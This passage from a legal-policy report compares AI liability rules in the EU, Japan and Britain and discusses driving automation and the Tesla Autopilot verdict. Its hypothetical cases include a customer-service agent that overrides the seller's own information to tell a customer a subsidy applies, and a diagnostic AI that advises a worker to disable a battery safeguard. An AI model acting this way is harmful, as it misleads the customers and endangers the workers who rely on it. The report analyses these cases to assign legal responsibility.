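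The national laws will also differ somewhat, although states generally may not be stricter or more lenient than the Directive. States may restrict the development risk defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which would make the last presumption in the table easier to obtain. Reed Smith points out that the Directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

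### The harms it leaves out

Only natural persons can claim for their injuries and losses, which must result from one of three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

An agent that deletes someone's family photographs can therefore make its developer liable, unless the owner can restore them at no cost. If it deletes a shop's customer records, the shop has no claim under the Directive. Data used for both work and leisure is also excluded, although a laptop used for both is covered.

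Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. This excludes much of what goes wrong with office agents. The insurance broker's agent infringed the customer's privacy when it sent medical details to a stranger. A hiring agent that rejects older applicants discriminates, and an agent that pays the wrong supplier causes a financial loss. The victims may have claims under other laws, such as data protection law, but the directive's strict liability mostly protects people from agents that control physical things.

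The Directive also excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Charging for the software counts as commercial activity, and so does taking users' personal data for most purposes. A company that builds volunteers' code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code, though the volunteers are not.

### The deployer that changes nothing

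If the robot had belonged to a nursery that used it unmodified, the child could still claim against the manufacturer and the importer. The nursery would not be liable under the Directive because it did not make, import or supply the robot. The same is true of a hospital or an employer that uses an AI system as sold.

The parents would have to claim against the nursery under national law, usually that of the country where the injury occurred. They may have a contract with the nursery to rely on. If not, national rules usually require a victim to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, as the European Commission explained when it proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022. The parents might prove fault by showing that a reasonable nursery would not run the robot while children were on the floor. Many countries have strict liability for particular dangers such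 as cars, but a cleaning robot is unlikely to be one of them.

This leaves the victim in a weaker position when the product was safe but its user was careless. That victim would have been better off under either of two proposals that never became law.

### Frontend and backend operators

In October 2020, the European Parliament passed *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution asking the Commission for a regulation on operators of AI systems, by 626 votes to 25. Parliament's draft compared an operator to the owner of a car, who controls a risk and should answer for it.

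Under the draft, a "frontend operator" has some control over a system's risks and also benefits from its operation. A "backend operator" continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support. Control means any action that influences how the system operates and so how far it exposes others to risk. The nursery would have been a frontend operator. The company running the robot's cloud service would have been a backend operator, unless product liability law already covered that company. They would have been jointly liable to the victim and then divided the cost according to how much control each had.

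The European Parliament wanted strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk systems, which an annex was to list. Operators would have paid up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. For other systems, courts would have presumed fault, but an operator could have avoided liability by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed its updates. An operator could not have excused itself in either case by saying that the system had acted autonomously.

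The draft would have given the victim a defendant who was easy to find, but its definition of control was very broad. A parent who sets the cleaning schedule at home influences the robot and benefits from it, so would arguably be a frontend operator too. The resolution also acknowledged that the backend operator's influence grows as systems become more autonomous. The nursery might therefore have had to pay first for a risk it hardly controlled, then recover the money from a much larger company.

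### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission's more modest proposal of 2022 kept fault as the basis of liability and postponed the question of strict liability to a review after five years. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and helped victims prove causation.

Someone harmed by a high-risk system first had to prove fault. A deployer could be at fault for ignoring the instructions or failing to monitor the system, and a provider for breaching certain AI Act requirements, such as the one on human oversight. If the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced what the system did, the court would presume that it had. The victim still had to show that the system's output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only where the link between the fault and the output was excessively difficult to prove.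 If the nursery's instructions allowed the robot only in empty rooms, the parents could have relied on that breach without explaining how it led the software to drive the robot at their child.

The proposal did not cover harm where an AI system only gave advice and a person then acted on it. The Commission reasoned that such harm is as easy to trace as harm from any other human mistake. The proposal would have covered an agent that acts alone, but might not have covered one that waits for a clerk's approval, even if the clerk approved everything without reading it.

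The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The official notice followed on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). American opposition may have contributed, since the announcement came just after Vice President Vance criticised European AI rules in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argues that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that governments generally lacked interest and that some doubted the EU needed more rules once product liability covered software.

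According to Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations*, technology companies made the same argument, and the German MEP Andreas Schwab wanted to see the AI Act's effects first. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". In IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, he said that the AI Act aims to prevent harm, whereas liability rules apply once it has happened.

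Both sides also complained of fragmentation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules across the EU, as IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports. Voss warned in ECA Maastricht's *EU drops AI Liability Directive* that without it, companies and victims would face 27 different national approaches. Virkkunen was partly right, because the proposal let states adopt rules more favourable to victims and define fault themselves. But withdrawing it does not make national laws more alike, and in 2022 the Commission had predicted that states would adopt different rules if the EU did nothing.

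The argument that product liability already covers AI is convincing for the child's claim against the robot's manufacturer. It is much weaker for claims against deployers and for harms that the Product Liability Directive excludes. The withdrawn proposal would have helped businesses as well as individuals, for any damage recognised by national law. If a company's AI agent now destroys another firm's customer records, the firm that lost the records has to prove fault and causation under national law, without the presumption the Commission proposed.

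## Japan's civil liability guidance: AI that assists and AI that replaces

Japan has no special liability statute for AI. Its policy is to rely on existing law and voluntary guidelines, and to consider new rules only for risks that it cannot expect businesses to deal with themselves. Someone harmed by an AI system therefore has to sue under ordinary tort law, and there are few judgments on how that law applies to AI. The economy ministry (METI) offers an interpretation in its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, published on 9 April 2026. The guidance summarises the discussions of a study group of legal and technical experts.

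The guidance creates no new rules, and the courts are free to disagree with it. It deals mainly with negligence and product liability for harm to third parties, who often have no contract with the companies involved. Japanese product liability law applies only to movable things. Software can make a robot defective, but software sold on its own is not a product in Japan, although it is under the new EU directive. Most claims about office agents will therefore depend on negligence, and it is hard to say who was careless when no human made the decision.

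### What places a system in each type

METI divides AI into two types. "Assistive/supportive" AI only helps a business user decide, and a human makes the final judgement or takes the final action. "Dependable/substitutive" AI replaces all or part of a human's judgement or action, and the user is meant to rely on it. METI believes most AI today is assistive.

Some AI can only be assistive. This applies if:

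- the AI does not really do the human's job, as with a route planner that cannot see the road;
- a regulatory law requires a human to make the final judgement;
- the output might infringe someone's rights, so a human has to check it, as with a generated advertising image that may resemble a celebrity.

Any other system is substitutive if its supplier provides it as a replacement for human judgement and it passes two tests. The first test is necessity, which means the AI must bring benefits that would be hard to achieve with a human involved, such as processing more work than any staff could handle. The second is accuracy and safety, which usually means working at least as well as a reasonable person in the same job. A system that is weak at part of the job can still pass the second test if the whole process, including human reviewers, reaches that level. A system that fails either test is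 generally assistive.

The idea of a substitutive type comes from two Supreme Court judgments on cash machines, from 1993 and 2003. When a thief withdraws money with a genuine card and the right PIN, no bank employee has made a mistake, so the Court asked whether the bank had taken care, in managing the system as a whole, to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible. Neither case was about tort, so they are only an analogy.

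METI classifies AI by "the manner in which it is used", so the same product can be assistive in one business and substitutive in another. But a company cannot make a system substitutive just by leaving it unsupervised, because the system must also be accurate enough for the job. If it isn't, it is still assistive in law, even when it acts entirely on its own, and the company is using it wrongly.

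If there is a dispute, a court decides which type of AI system it was, usually after the accident. A business that wants to rely on an AI system therefore has to make its own assessment first. METI suggests checking the system against the standards traditionally required for the work and testing it under real operating conditions. The assessment can also change, since updates or further learning may make a system less accurate. As good systems spread, courts may start comparing an AI system with other AI systems instead of with a person.

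### How the duties change

| Party | Assistive AI | Substitutive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Business user | Takes the same care as it would without AI | Builds a suitable work process around the AI and runs it with as little risk as possible; need not check every output |
| Developer or provider | Explains the AI's limits, proper use and important risks; may need to design against risks that the user cannot easily foresee or control | Takes reasonable design measures to reach and maintain the required accuracy and safety; explains the risks and where humans should stay involved |

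The developer of an assistive AI system is rarely liable to a third party, because the user is expected to catch the system's errors. METI cites a 2018 Fukushima District Court judgment about a driver who followed a car navigation system down a narrow, overgrown road and scratched the car. The court held that the manufacturers were not liable because the driver should have judged the road independently. The developer of a substitutive system cannot use this argument, because no one is expected to check each output before it can cause harm.

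### A lawyer who trusted invented cases

In one of METI's seven hypothetical cases, a company adapts another firm's language model into a research tool for lawyers. A lawyer enters the documents from a client's dispute, and the tool's output cites many precedents in the client's favor. The output matches the lawyer's own view, so the lawyer checks nothing and does not consider settling. Many of the precedents do not exist, most of the real ones do not help, and the client loses.

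The tool does work close to a lawyer's own, but METI treats it as assistive because of the Attorneys Act. Article 72 of the Act generally bars anyone except lawyers from handling legal cases for payment, so a company that offered the tool as a replacement for a lawyer might be breaking the law. The lawyer is very likely liable, since any competent lawyer would have confirmed that the precedents existed. The two companies are unlikely to be liable if each clearly explained its product's limits and risks to its own customer. They would be more likely to be liable if they had not, or if they had encouraged the lawyer's mistake.

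The Ministry of Justice's *ビジネス分野におけるＡＩ等法務業務支援サービス提供と弁護士法第７２条の関係について（ガイドライン概要）* (2026), a summary of guidelines issued in August on AI legal services for businesses, adds to the ministry's earlier interpretation of Article 72. If a company designs a service to do legal work automatically in response to prompts, the user's prompting can count as part of the company's own conduct. The company could not then easily argue that it had only supplied a tool, which supports METI's reason for keeping a lawyer in charge.

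Some members of the study group worried that the law might expect too much of users. The guidance records one opinion that people's attention seems to decline when they work with advanced AI, so a court should not automatically find a professional negligent for missing an error. METI's *第２回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 事務局説明資料* (2025), slides from the group's second meeting, records a related concern that users who bear all the responsibility for final decisions may see no reason to use AI. In response, METI's officials proposed discussing a case about image recognition.

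### A blade in a bag

In the published version of that kind of case, an inspection contractor uses an X-ray machine and another company's AI to check newly made bags for metal. Under specified conditions, the AI finds about 98% of foreign objects 1 mm or larger, and humans review images where its result is uncertain. This combination is more accurate than human inspectors alone and takes about half the time. After three years without a serious miss, the AI fails to detect a 2 cm cutter blade hidden behind part of a bag, and the blade injures a customer.

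METI considers this system highly likely to be substitutive. Its speed satisfies the test of necessity. On accuracy, METI relies on a 2014 Tokyo District Court judgment about a similar contract, which required the inspector to find most, though not necessarily all, of the objects that a person of average attentiveness would typically detect.

The contractor is more likely to be liable if it sent too few images to human reviewers, used inexperienced reviewers or never tested whether the AI had deteriorated. If its human review and testing were done well, one missed blade does not make it negligent. The AI's developer could be liable if it did not reduce errors as far as the work reasonably required, or did not explain where human review was still necessary. A court would also consider what level of accuracy the two companies had agreed on.

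The injured customer can claim against the bag's manufacturer without proving negligence, because a bag with a blade in it is a defective product. Someone harmed by a substitutive AI that only provides a service has no such claim, and may get no compensation if the developer and the user both took reasonable care.

Even if the contractor was careless, it can be hard to prove that the carelessness caused the harm. METI imagines a contractor that should have used an AI with 90% accuracy but used one with 70%, which then missed an object. If the better AI would have caught everything the worse one did, it would also have caught two-thirds of the objects the worse one missed. A two-thirds chance might not meet the "high degree of probability" that Japanese courts require. In some cases about Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, courts awarded damages in proportion to the probability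 of causation, but METI expects this approach to have limited use for AI.

### Robots in a warehouse

A logistics company buys 300 kg robots that carry goods around its warehouse at walking pace, among human workers. METI says their navigation may be substitutive. The robots let the company work at night, when staff are hard to find. The company has assessed the risks and restricted where and how the robots operate, and within those limits they can be at least as safe as human-driven forklifts.

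Because the robots are movable goods, their manufacturer is subject to product liability. The logistics company owes its workers a separate duty to keep them safe. METI describes three collisions:

| What went wrong | Manufacturer | Logistics company |
|---|---|---|
| A software bug made the robot underestimate its stopping distance | Probably liable for a design defect | Probably not liable, since it could hardly plan for the bug |
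| The company skipped maintenance, and dirt made the sensors less sensitive | Unlikely to be liable if it explained the maintenance and built in a safeguard, such as a warning about failing sensors | May be liable |
| The AI did not recognise a worker carrying a stepladder sideways, who then stepped suddenly into the robot's path | Unlikely to be liable if the separate stopping function worked and it had explained the AI's limits | May be liable if it should have stopped the robots while workers dealt with an unusual problem |

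If the injured worker was also careless, the court can reduce the damages.

METI considered two ways to decide whether the robot's navigation was defective: comparing accident statistics and judging whether a human driver would have avoided the same collision. Neither is enough for warehouse robots, because there is little data so far and a robot differs from a forklift in many ways. The guidance therefore gives most weight to whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the accident, considering the site and the risks the buyer was supposed to manage.

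The study group disagreed about bugs introduced by an update after delivery, because Japanese law generally judges a product as it was when the manufacturer handed it over. On one view, such a bug counts as a defect only if the robot already had a problem at delivery that made an update necessary. On the other, if updates were planned from the start, a court can judge the product as it was after the last update. The EU's directive makes manufacturers liable for defects in updates within their control. If a Japanese court took the first view, the injured worker would have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent.

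### The customer service agent

METI discusses agents only in a short supplement. The government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business define an agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. The agent in METI's case handles most customer support for a company that sells online courses. It can read the company's manuals and product information and search the internet.

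A customer asks an AI agent whether a public subsidy covers a course. According to the seller's own information, it does not, but the agent finds information online suggesting that the subsidy applies widely. It tells the customer that the course qualifies and is worth considering. The customer enrols and then finds out that there is no subsidy for it.

METI says this agent could be either AI that assists or AI that replaces. Shorter waiting times and better service at night are reasons to let AI make some decisions. Accuracy is harder to establish, because courts are quick to expect more care from a business that gives consumers information important to a purchase. Courts would ask whether the agent was designed to be able to answer questions about subsidies accurately, and what unusual events led to the wrong answer. If the agent could not be accurate enough alone, they would ask whether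 the seller passed such questions to a human.

If the agent is substitutive, the seller has to build and run its customer support process properly. This may include choosing a sufficiently accurate agent, involving humans where necessary and improving the system after mistakes. The seller may also need to tell customers that an AI wrote the answer and that it could be wrong. The developer may have to make sure the agent handles outside information and tools appropriately, and explain which questions need a human.

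If the agent is assistive, the seller should use it only to support its own judgement. An employee who relied on the wrong answer may have been careless, which would make the seller liable as the employer. The seller may also be liable for having too few people to check the answers. The developer mainly has to explain the agent's functions and risks, including the risks of using outside tools. If the agent tends to behave unexpectedly in ways the seller cannot easily handle, the developer may also have to design the agent to reduce those risks.

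METI does not describe an employee checking the answer before the customer sees it. So if the agent was too inaccurate to be substitutive, the seller would probably be liable for using an assistive system without checking its answer. The seller's best defence is that its agent was normally accurate and this mistake was exceptional.

METI leaves most of the practical questions open. It says it is "difficult to set out in specific, case-by-case terms" who is liable, because methods for managing agents' risks are still developing and depend heavily on the technology and its use. It expects later versions of the AI Guidelines for Business to give more detail. The case it considers is also fairly simple, since the agent only gives wrong information. METI recognises that agents choose and use tools by themselves, but does not consider a case where an agent cancels an insurance policy or pays the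 wrong supplier.

METI's *第４回 AI 利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2026), the minutes of the study group's January meeting, records members' doubts about the draft of this case. One member was not convinced that customer support needed AI judgement and suggested a more advanced task. Another view was that the user could still be liable after taking every possible care. This goes beyond the published guidance, under which reasonable precautions make a finding of negligence less likely even if the agent gives a wrong answer.

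### When the user stops checking

If the lawyer had checked the research tool's answers for a year, found no errors and then stopped checking, the tool would still not be substitutive, and the lawyer would owe the client the same care as before. In another of METI's cases, a delivery driver follows an AI's route onto an unsuitable road and damages a customer's goods. The driver and the employer are probably both liable. Managers might also be at fault if they had ordered drivers to always follow the AI.

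This answer works less well when checking would not reveal the error. METI also describes a rental company whose AI scores prospective tenants and disadvantages women. An employee cannot see the bias in a single score. METI still calls the system assistive, but says the company may have to check the model's overall fairness and decide where humans should intervene. These duties are similar to those for a substitutive system. In January, one member of the study group called the tenant-scoring system a grey area that could fall into either type.

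### When the seller chooses the label

Calling a product assistive benefits its seller, because the seller then mostly has to explain the product, while the customer has to check the results. The guidance only partly addresses this problem. METI's list of factors for deciding which type an AI is includes its functions, setting, accuracy, safety and risks, along with any specialised nature and regulation, but not the seller's label.

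However, a substitutive system must also be "provided on the assumption" that it will replace human judgement. That assumption is harder to prove if the seller consistently describes its product as "for reference only". If a seller's advertisements promise to replace a whole support team but its manual contains a disclaimer, a court could reasonably give the advertisements more weight, but METI sets no rule for such a conflict.

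In METI's last robot example, a warehouse robot has an AI that diagnoses faults. When the battery overheats, the AI diagnoses a faulty temperature sensor and advises a worker to disable the safeguard that prevents charging. The worker does so, and the battery catches fire. METI considers it important to state clearly in the manual which type the AI is, because users who are not maintenance experts may trust it too much.

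If the AI is substitutive, a court would compare its advice with an ordinary technician's, and the advice would probably count as unsafe. If it is assistive and came with proper warnings, the bad advice would not itself be a design defect. The label can therefore change who is responsible for the advice, but in both cases the manufacturer may be liable for a design that lets ordinary employees disable the safeguard at all.

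The study group also discussed a more innocent mismatch, in which a company sells an AI as assistive but the customer uses it as substitutive. One member concluded that this made the seller's explanations important. A seller that knows its customers cannot realistically check the output should probably do more than give a warning, because METI recognises a duty to design against risks that users cannot easily control.

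### What the guidance leaves to the courts

The study group did not consider open-source AI, or cases where the developer, the provider and the user are three separate companies. The legal research case involves two suppliers and a lawyer, but METI treats each supplier as both the developer and the provider of its own product. In the inspection case, the contractor is both provider and user. For longer chains, METI says only that each company's duties may depend on its role. If volunteers publish a model and a business downloads it, it is unclear who must give the explanations that the assistive type depends on.

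Victims also get less help with evidence in Japan than under the EU's directive. A court can order a company to produce documents, but the company may object that they contain trade secrets, and the court then weighs the harm of disclosure against the need for the evidence. Japanese courts have sometimes presumed negligence in medical and environmental cases. METI thinks they could do the same for AI in exceptional circumstances, based on factors such as serious injury and high uncertainty.

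In *経済産業省による「AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き」の公表*, a commentary from the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, Shirane and Yasuda (2026) point out that some AI systems may not fit neatly into either type. They expect that responsibility for advanced agents will have to be analyzed case by case, and think businesses will have to wait for court decisions to learn how much care the law requires. In the meantime, they advise businesses to keep monitoring their systems and to review how they have divided responsibilities with outside contractors.

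PwC Legal Japan's *AI エージェント利用者に求められる AI ガバナンス* (2026) says that an agent does not automatically count as substitutive AI, and that following the AI Guidelines for Business may not be enough to reduce the risk of liability. For agents, those guidelines recommend regular log reviews and a system for reporting abnormal operations immediately. But the duty of care depends on tort law and the facts of each case. Because the risk only materializes in a dispute, the firm advises businesses to consider past judgments and what they could prove in court. PwC sells this kind of advice, but METI also says that following the guidelines does not by itself rule out negligence.

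## Driving automation: when the person at the wheel stops being the driver

Under Japan's guidance, a court decides after an accident whether the user was entitled to rely on an AI system. For cars, engineers and legislators have tried to settle that question in advance. An industry standard classifies driving features by what the human still has to do. A British statute, mostly not yet in force, will free the person at the wheel from criminal liability for how the car drives if nobody needs to watch it. Many cars that can steer themselves still need an attentive driver, and in 2025 an American jury had to decide how much a manufacturer was at fault for a crash in which the driver had looked away.

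### The line between Levels 2 and 3

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the current edition of J3016, a standard from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. The standard's six levels divide up the "dynamic driving task", which means steering, accelerating and braking, as well as watching the road and reacting to it.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
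|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in at once when needed |
| 3 | Performs the whole task in limited conditions | Need not watch, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Performs the whole task in limited conditions and can reach a safe state unaided | Can be a passenger |
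| 5 | Performs the whole task wherever a human could drive | Can be a passenger |

Levels 2 and 3 can look identical from the outside, because in both the car steers and brakes while the human does neither. They differ in who has to monitor the road for hazards, such as a lorry parked across the lane. At Level 2 the human does, and the standard still treats them as the driver. At Level 3 the system does, and the human becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may look away but has to stay able to drive and respond when the car issues a request to take over. The user is also supposed to react without a request to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension. After issuing a request, the car should be able to keep driving for at least several seconds.

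A level applies to a feature, so one car can have a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic and a Level 2 feature for everything else. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, much as a provider chooses a system's intended purpose under the EU AI Act. This creates a similar temptation, because a company with a very capable system can call it Level 2 and leave the customer to supervise it.

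The levels do not determine who is liable. One of SAE International's principles in the 2018 edition of J3016 was that the standard should be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", though it also hoped to help people drafting laws. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" in the standard, reasoning that even the most advanced car still follows its users' commands. ISO, which worked with SAE International on the 2021 edition, is similarly strict about the word in its AI vocabulary. Journalists use it more loosely. For example, CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) took the point of the new edition to be that Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous, which implies that Levels 3 to 5 are.

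### Britain asks whether anyone is watching

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* draws its main line in almost the same place as SAE's levels, though it does not use them. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A car that needs a driver's constant attention therefore does not meet the definition, however well it drives.

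To authorise a car, the transport secretary must be satisfied that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in stated places and conditions. The benchmark for safety is a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. The test is whether the car can drive this way without being watched, so an owner who keeps watching an authorised car does not lose any protection.

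Authorisation creates two legal roles. The first is the authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard while the authorisation lasts. The company must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job. A public register will name the company for every authorisation, so someone hit by one of these cars won't have to work out which of several suppliers to complain about, a difficulty with agents built from several companies' parts. If the car does something that would be a traffic offence for a human driver, the regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend the authorisation.

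The other role is the "user-in-charge", a person in the car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while an authorised feature is engaged. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven. If the car runs a red light, the company is responsible.

The immunity does not cover everything a driver normally answers for. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), explains that the user must hold a licence, be sober, stay awake and remain in the driving seat. They may watch a film on the car's built-in screen but may not use a phone. They are still liable for unpaid tolls and for leaving the car parked illegally. They also lose the immunity if they tamper with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

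### A crash thirteen seconds after the demand

The car can end the immunity by issuing a "transition demand", which tells the user to take control within a set period. The Act leaves the length of the period to later rules. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, and the Department for Transport calls this a de facto international benchmark. At 70 mph, a car covers about 310 metres in ten seconds.

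Suppose the British rules are in force with a ten-second period. A user-in-charge is watching a film on the motorway when the car detects roadworks it cannot handle. At second 0, it sounds an alarm and switches off the film. The user's legal position depends on when the crash happens and what the car was doing.

| Crash | What the user did | Can the user be prosecuted for the driving? |
|---|---|---|
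| Second 6 | Nothing yet | No. The transition period is still running |
| Second 8 | Took the wheel at second 7 | Not if the car's earlier driving caused the crash and the user drove as well as a careful and competent driver could |
| Second 13, with the car still at full speed | Nothing | Probably not. The car should have dealt safely with a user who did not respond |
| Second 13, with the car braking to a stop as designed | Nothing | Yes, if failing to take over amounts to an offence |

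The last two rows differ because the rules must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that a car copes safely when nobody responds to its demand. If a breach of that requirement causes the crash, the user keeps the immunity even after the time has run out. The demand must also be perceptible to anyone who could legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, and the car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends.

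The user's offence in the last row is less clear. According to the department, the user becomes responsible for the car's driving behaviour once the period is over. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, however, the user is treated as the driver but not as having brought about things that the car in fact did. The user would therefore most naturally be charged with failing to act, and a court would have to decide how serious it is to take three seconds longer than the rules allow.

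The Act differs from J3016 on mechanical failures. If the suspension breaks and the car never issues a demand to take over, SAE's fallback-ready user is still supposed to react. The British user doesn't have to react to keep the immunity, which ends only after a proper demand or in one of the listed exceptions. This protects the user more and gives the company a strong reason to make sure the car detects its own faults.

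To claim the immunity, the user must prove in court that they were in charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. If the crash happened around second 10, the proof could depend on the car's log. Cars will probably have to record when they start and stop driving themselves. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland recommended that cars also record transition demands and that the data be kept for 39 months, a period the government is considering. For the third row, the user only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

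The victim can mostly ignore this. Under an earlier statute, from 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle must compensate the victim if the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The same policy must also cover the human's driving, so the same insurer is likely to pay whether the crash happens at second 6 or second 8.

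Whether the user counts as the driver may matter more when the user is hurt. While the car drives itself, the user can claim for their own injuries, but a driver who causes a crash normally can't. A user who grabs the wheel at second 7 to prevent an accident may therefore be worse off than one who sits still, unless they can show that the car's earlier driving was to blame. It would be odd for a court to let that result stand, but the department does not discuss the case.

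### When nobody is in charge

Some vehicles will carry only passengers or parcels, with no user-in-charge. The Act provides for a licensed operator for these journeys, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The operator may be the same company as the self-driving entity. It might send help to a stranded car, or have someone in a control room identify an object that the car doesn't recognise. The department thinks such remote assistance should never be safety-critical, and that the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. It has asked for evidence on how many vehicles one assistant should look after at once.

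The passengers of such a vehicle have no driving duties, but they may still need help that a driver used to provide. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found no convincing plans for when a passenger is assaulted or has a medical emergency, and pointed out that the proposed services would have no driver to help disabled people board.

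Little of this applies yet. The sections on authorisation were still not in force in June 2026. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The transport secretary cannot authorise a car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's consultation on the draft statement, *Automated vehicles* (2026), leaves the safety of the handover to other rules. Anyone in Britain who uses a Level 2 feature today is the driver.

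Permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, but the civil penalties for breaking the permit rules did not take effect at the same time, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee reported that companies were testing cars in London but that no fully driverless passenger service had launched anywhere in Europe.

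The other part concerns advertising. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), from 7 January 2027 companies may not market a car to British users as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous", or say that it can "drive itself", unless the government has authorised or listed it as able to do so. A separate offence under the Act covers any business communication likely to mislead users about whether a car can drive itself, even if it avoids the banned words. Both rules exist because people who believe the car is driving may stop watching the road.

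### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was seriously injured.

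Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. McGee was not watching the road, although the system required him to, and he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let people use it elsewhere, and had led them to trust it too much. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes some of the marketing that the judge considered before trial, including a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. The footage was staged. From January, a company that advertised a Level 2 car to British buyers in those words would be breaking the law.

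On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla owed $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The other $43 million was its share of the compensation for the victims' losses, which implies a total of about $130 million in compensation. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by the defence-side law firm WSHB, this was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death directly tied to Autopilot's operation.

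Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the region, where the case was still pending in August. In July, business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the law should not oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive award is excessive (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief in favour of reversal. If the court struck out only the punitive damages, Tesla would still owe about $43 million.

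A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can bring it back, according to Electrek.

The verdict shows that a manufacturer cannot pass all liability to the driver by calling its product driver assistance. But the label may still help the manufacturer. The jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee, and it would have been much harder to blame him for looking for his phone if he had been using a Level 3 system, which does not require the user to watch the road. The jury's percentages do not bind anyone else, and different evidence about marketing could have changed them.

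### Whom people blame when both make a mistake

The jury's split raises the question of whether people tend to blame the human whatever the evidence. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Their five studies described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to monitor the first and correct errors. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death, on a 100-point scale.

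When only one driver erred, for example by overriding a correct decision and steering into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. The results changed when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. In the first study, which recruited 786 Americans online, the human then received about 17 points more blame than the machine for the same kind of failure. The difference seemed to come from leniency towards the machine. A machine at the wheel received 68 points when another machine monitored it, but 57 when a human did.

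Awad and colleagues concluded that juries would probably be too easy on manufacturers and that federal safety rules might be needed. The later studies make this less convincing. The gap in blame between the human and the machine fell to about 11 points when participants read a realistic newspaper article, and to 2.6 points when the researchers repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. People in the repeated study still blamed the human more, and the difference is statistically reliable, but both drivers scored above 60, so the machine also received a great deal of blame.

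A later study by Beckers and colleagues, published in 2022, broadly supports this finding, though it did not repeat the experiment exactly. Participants mainly blamed the driver of a partially automated car, even though they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid.

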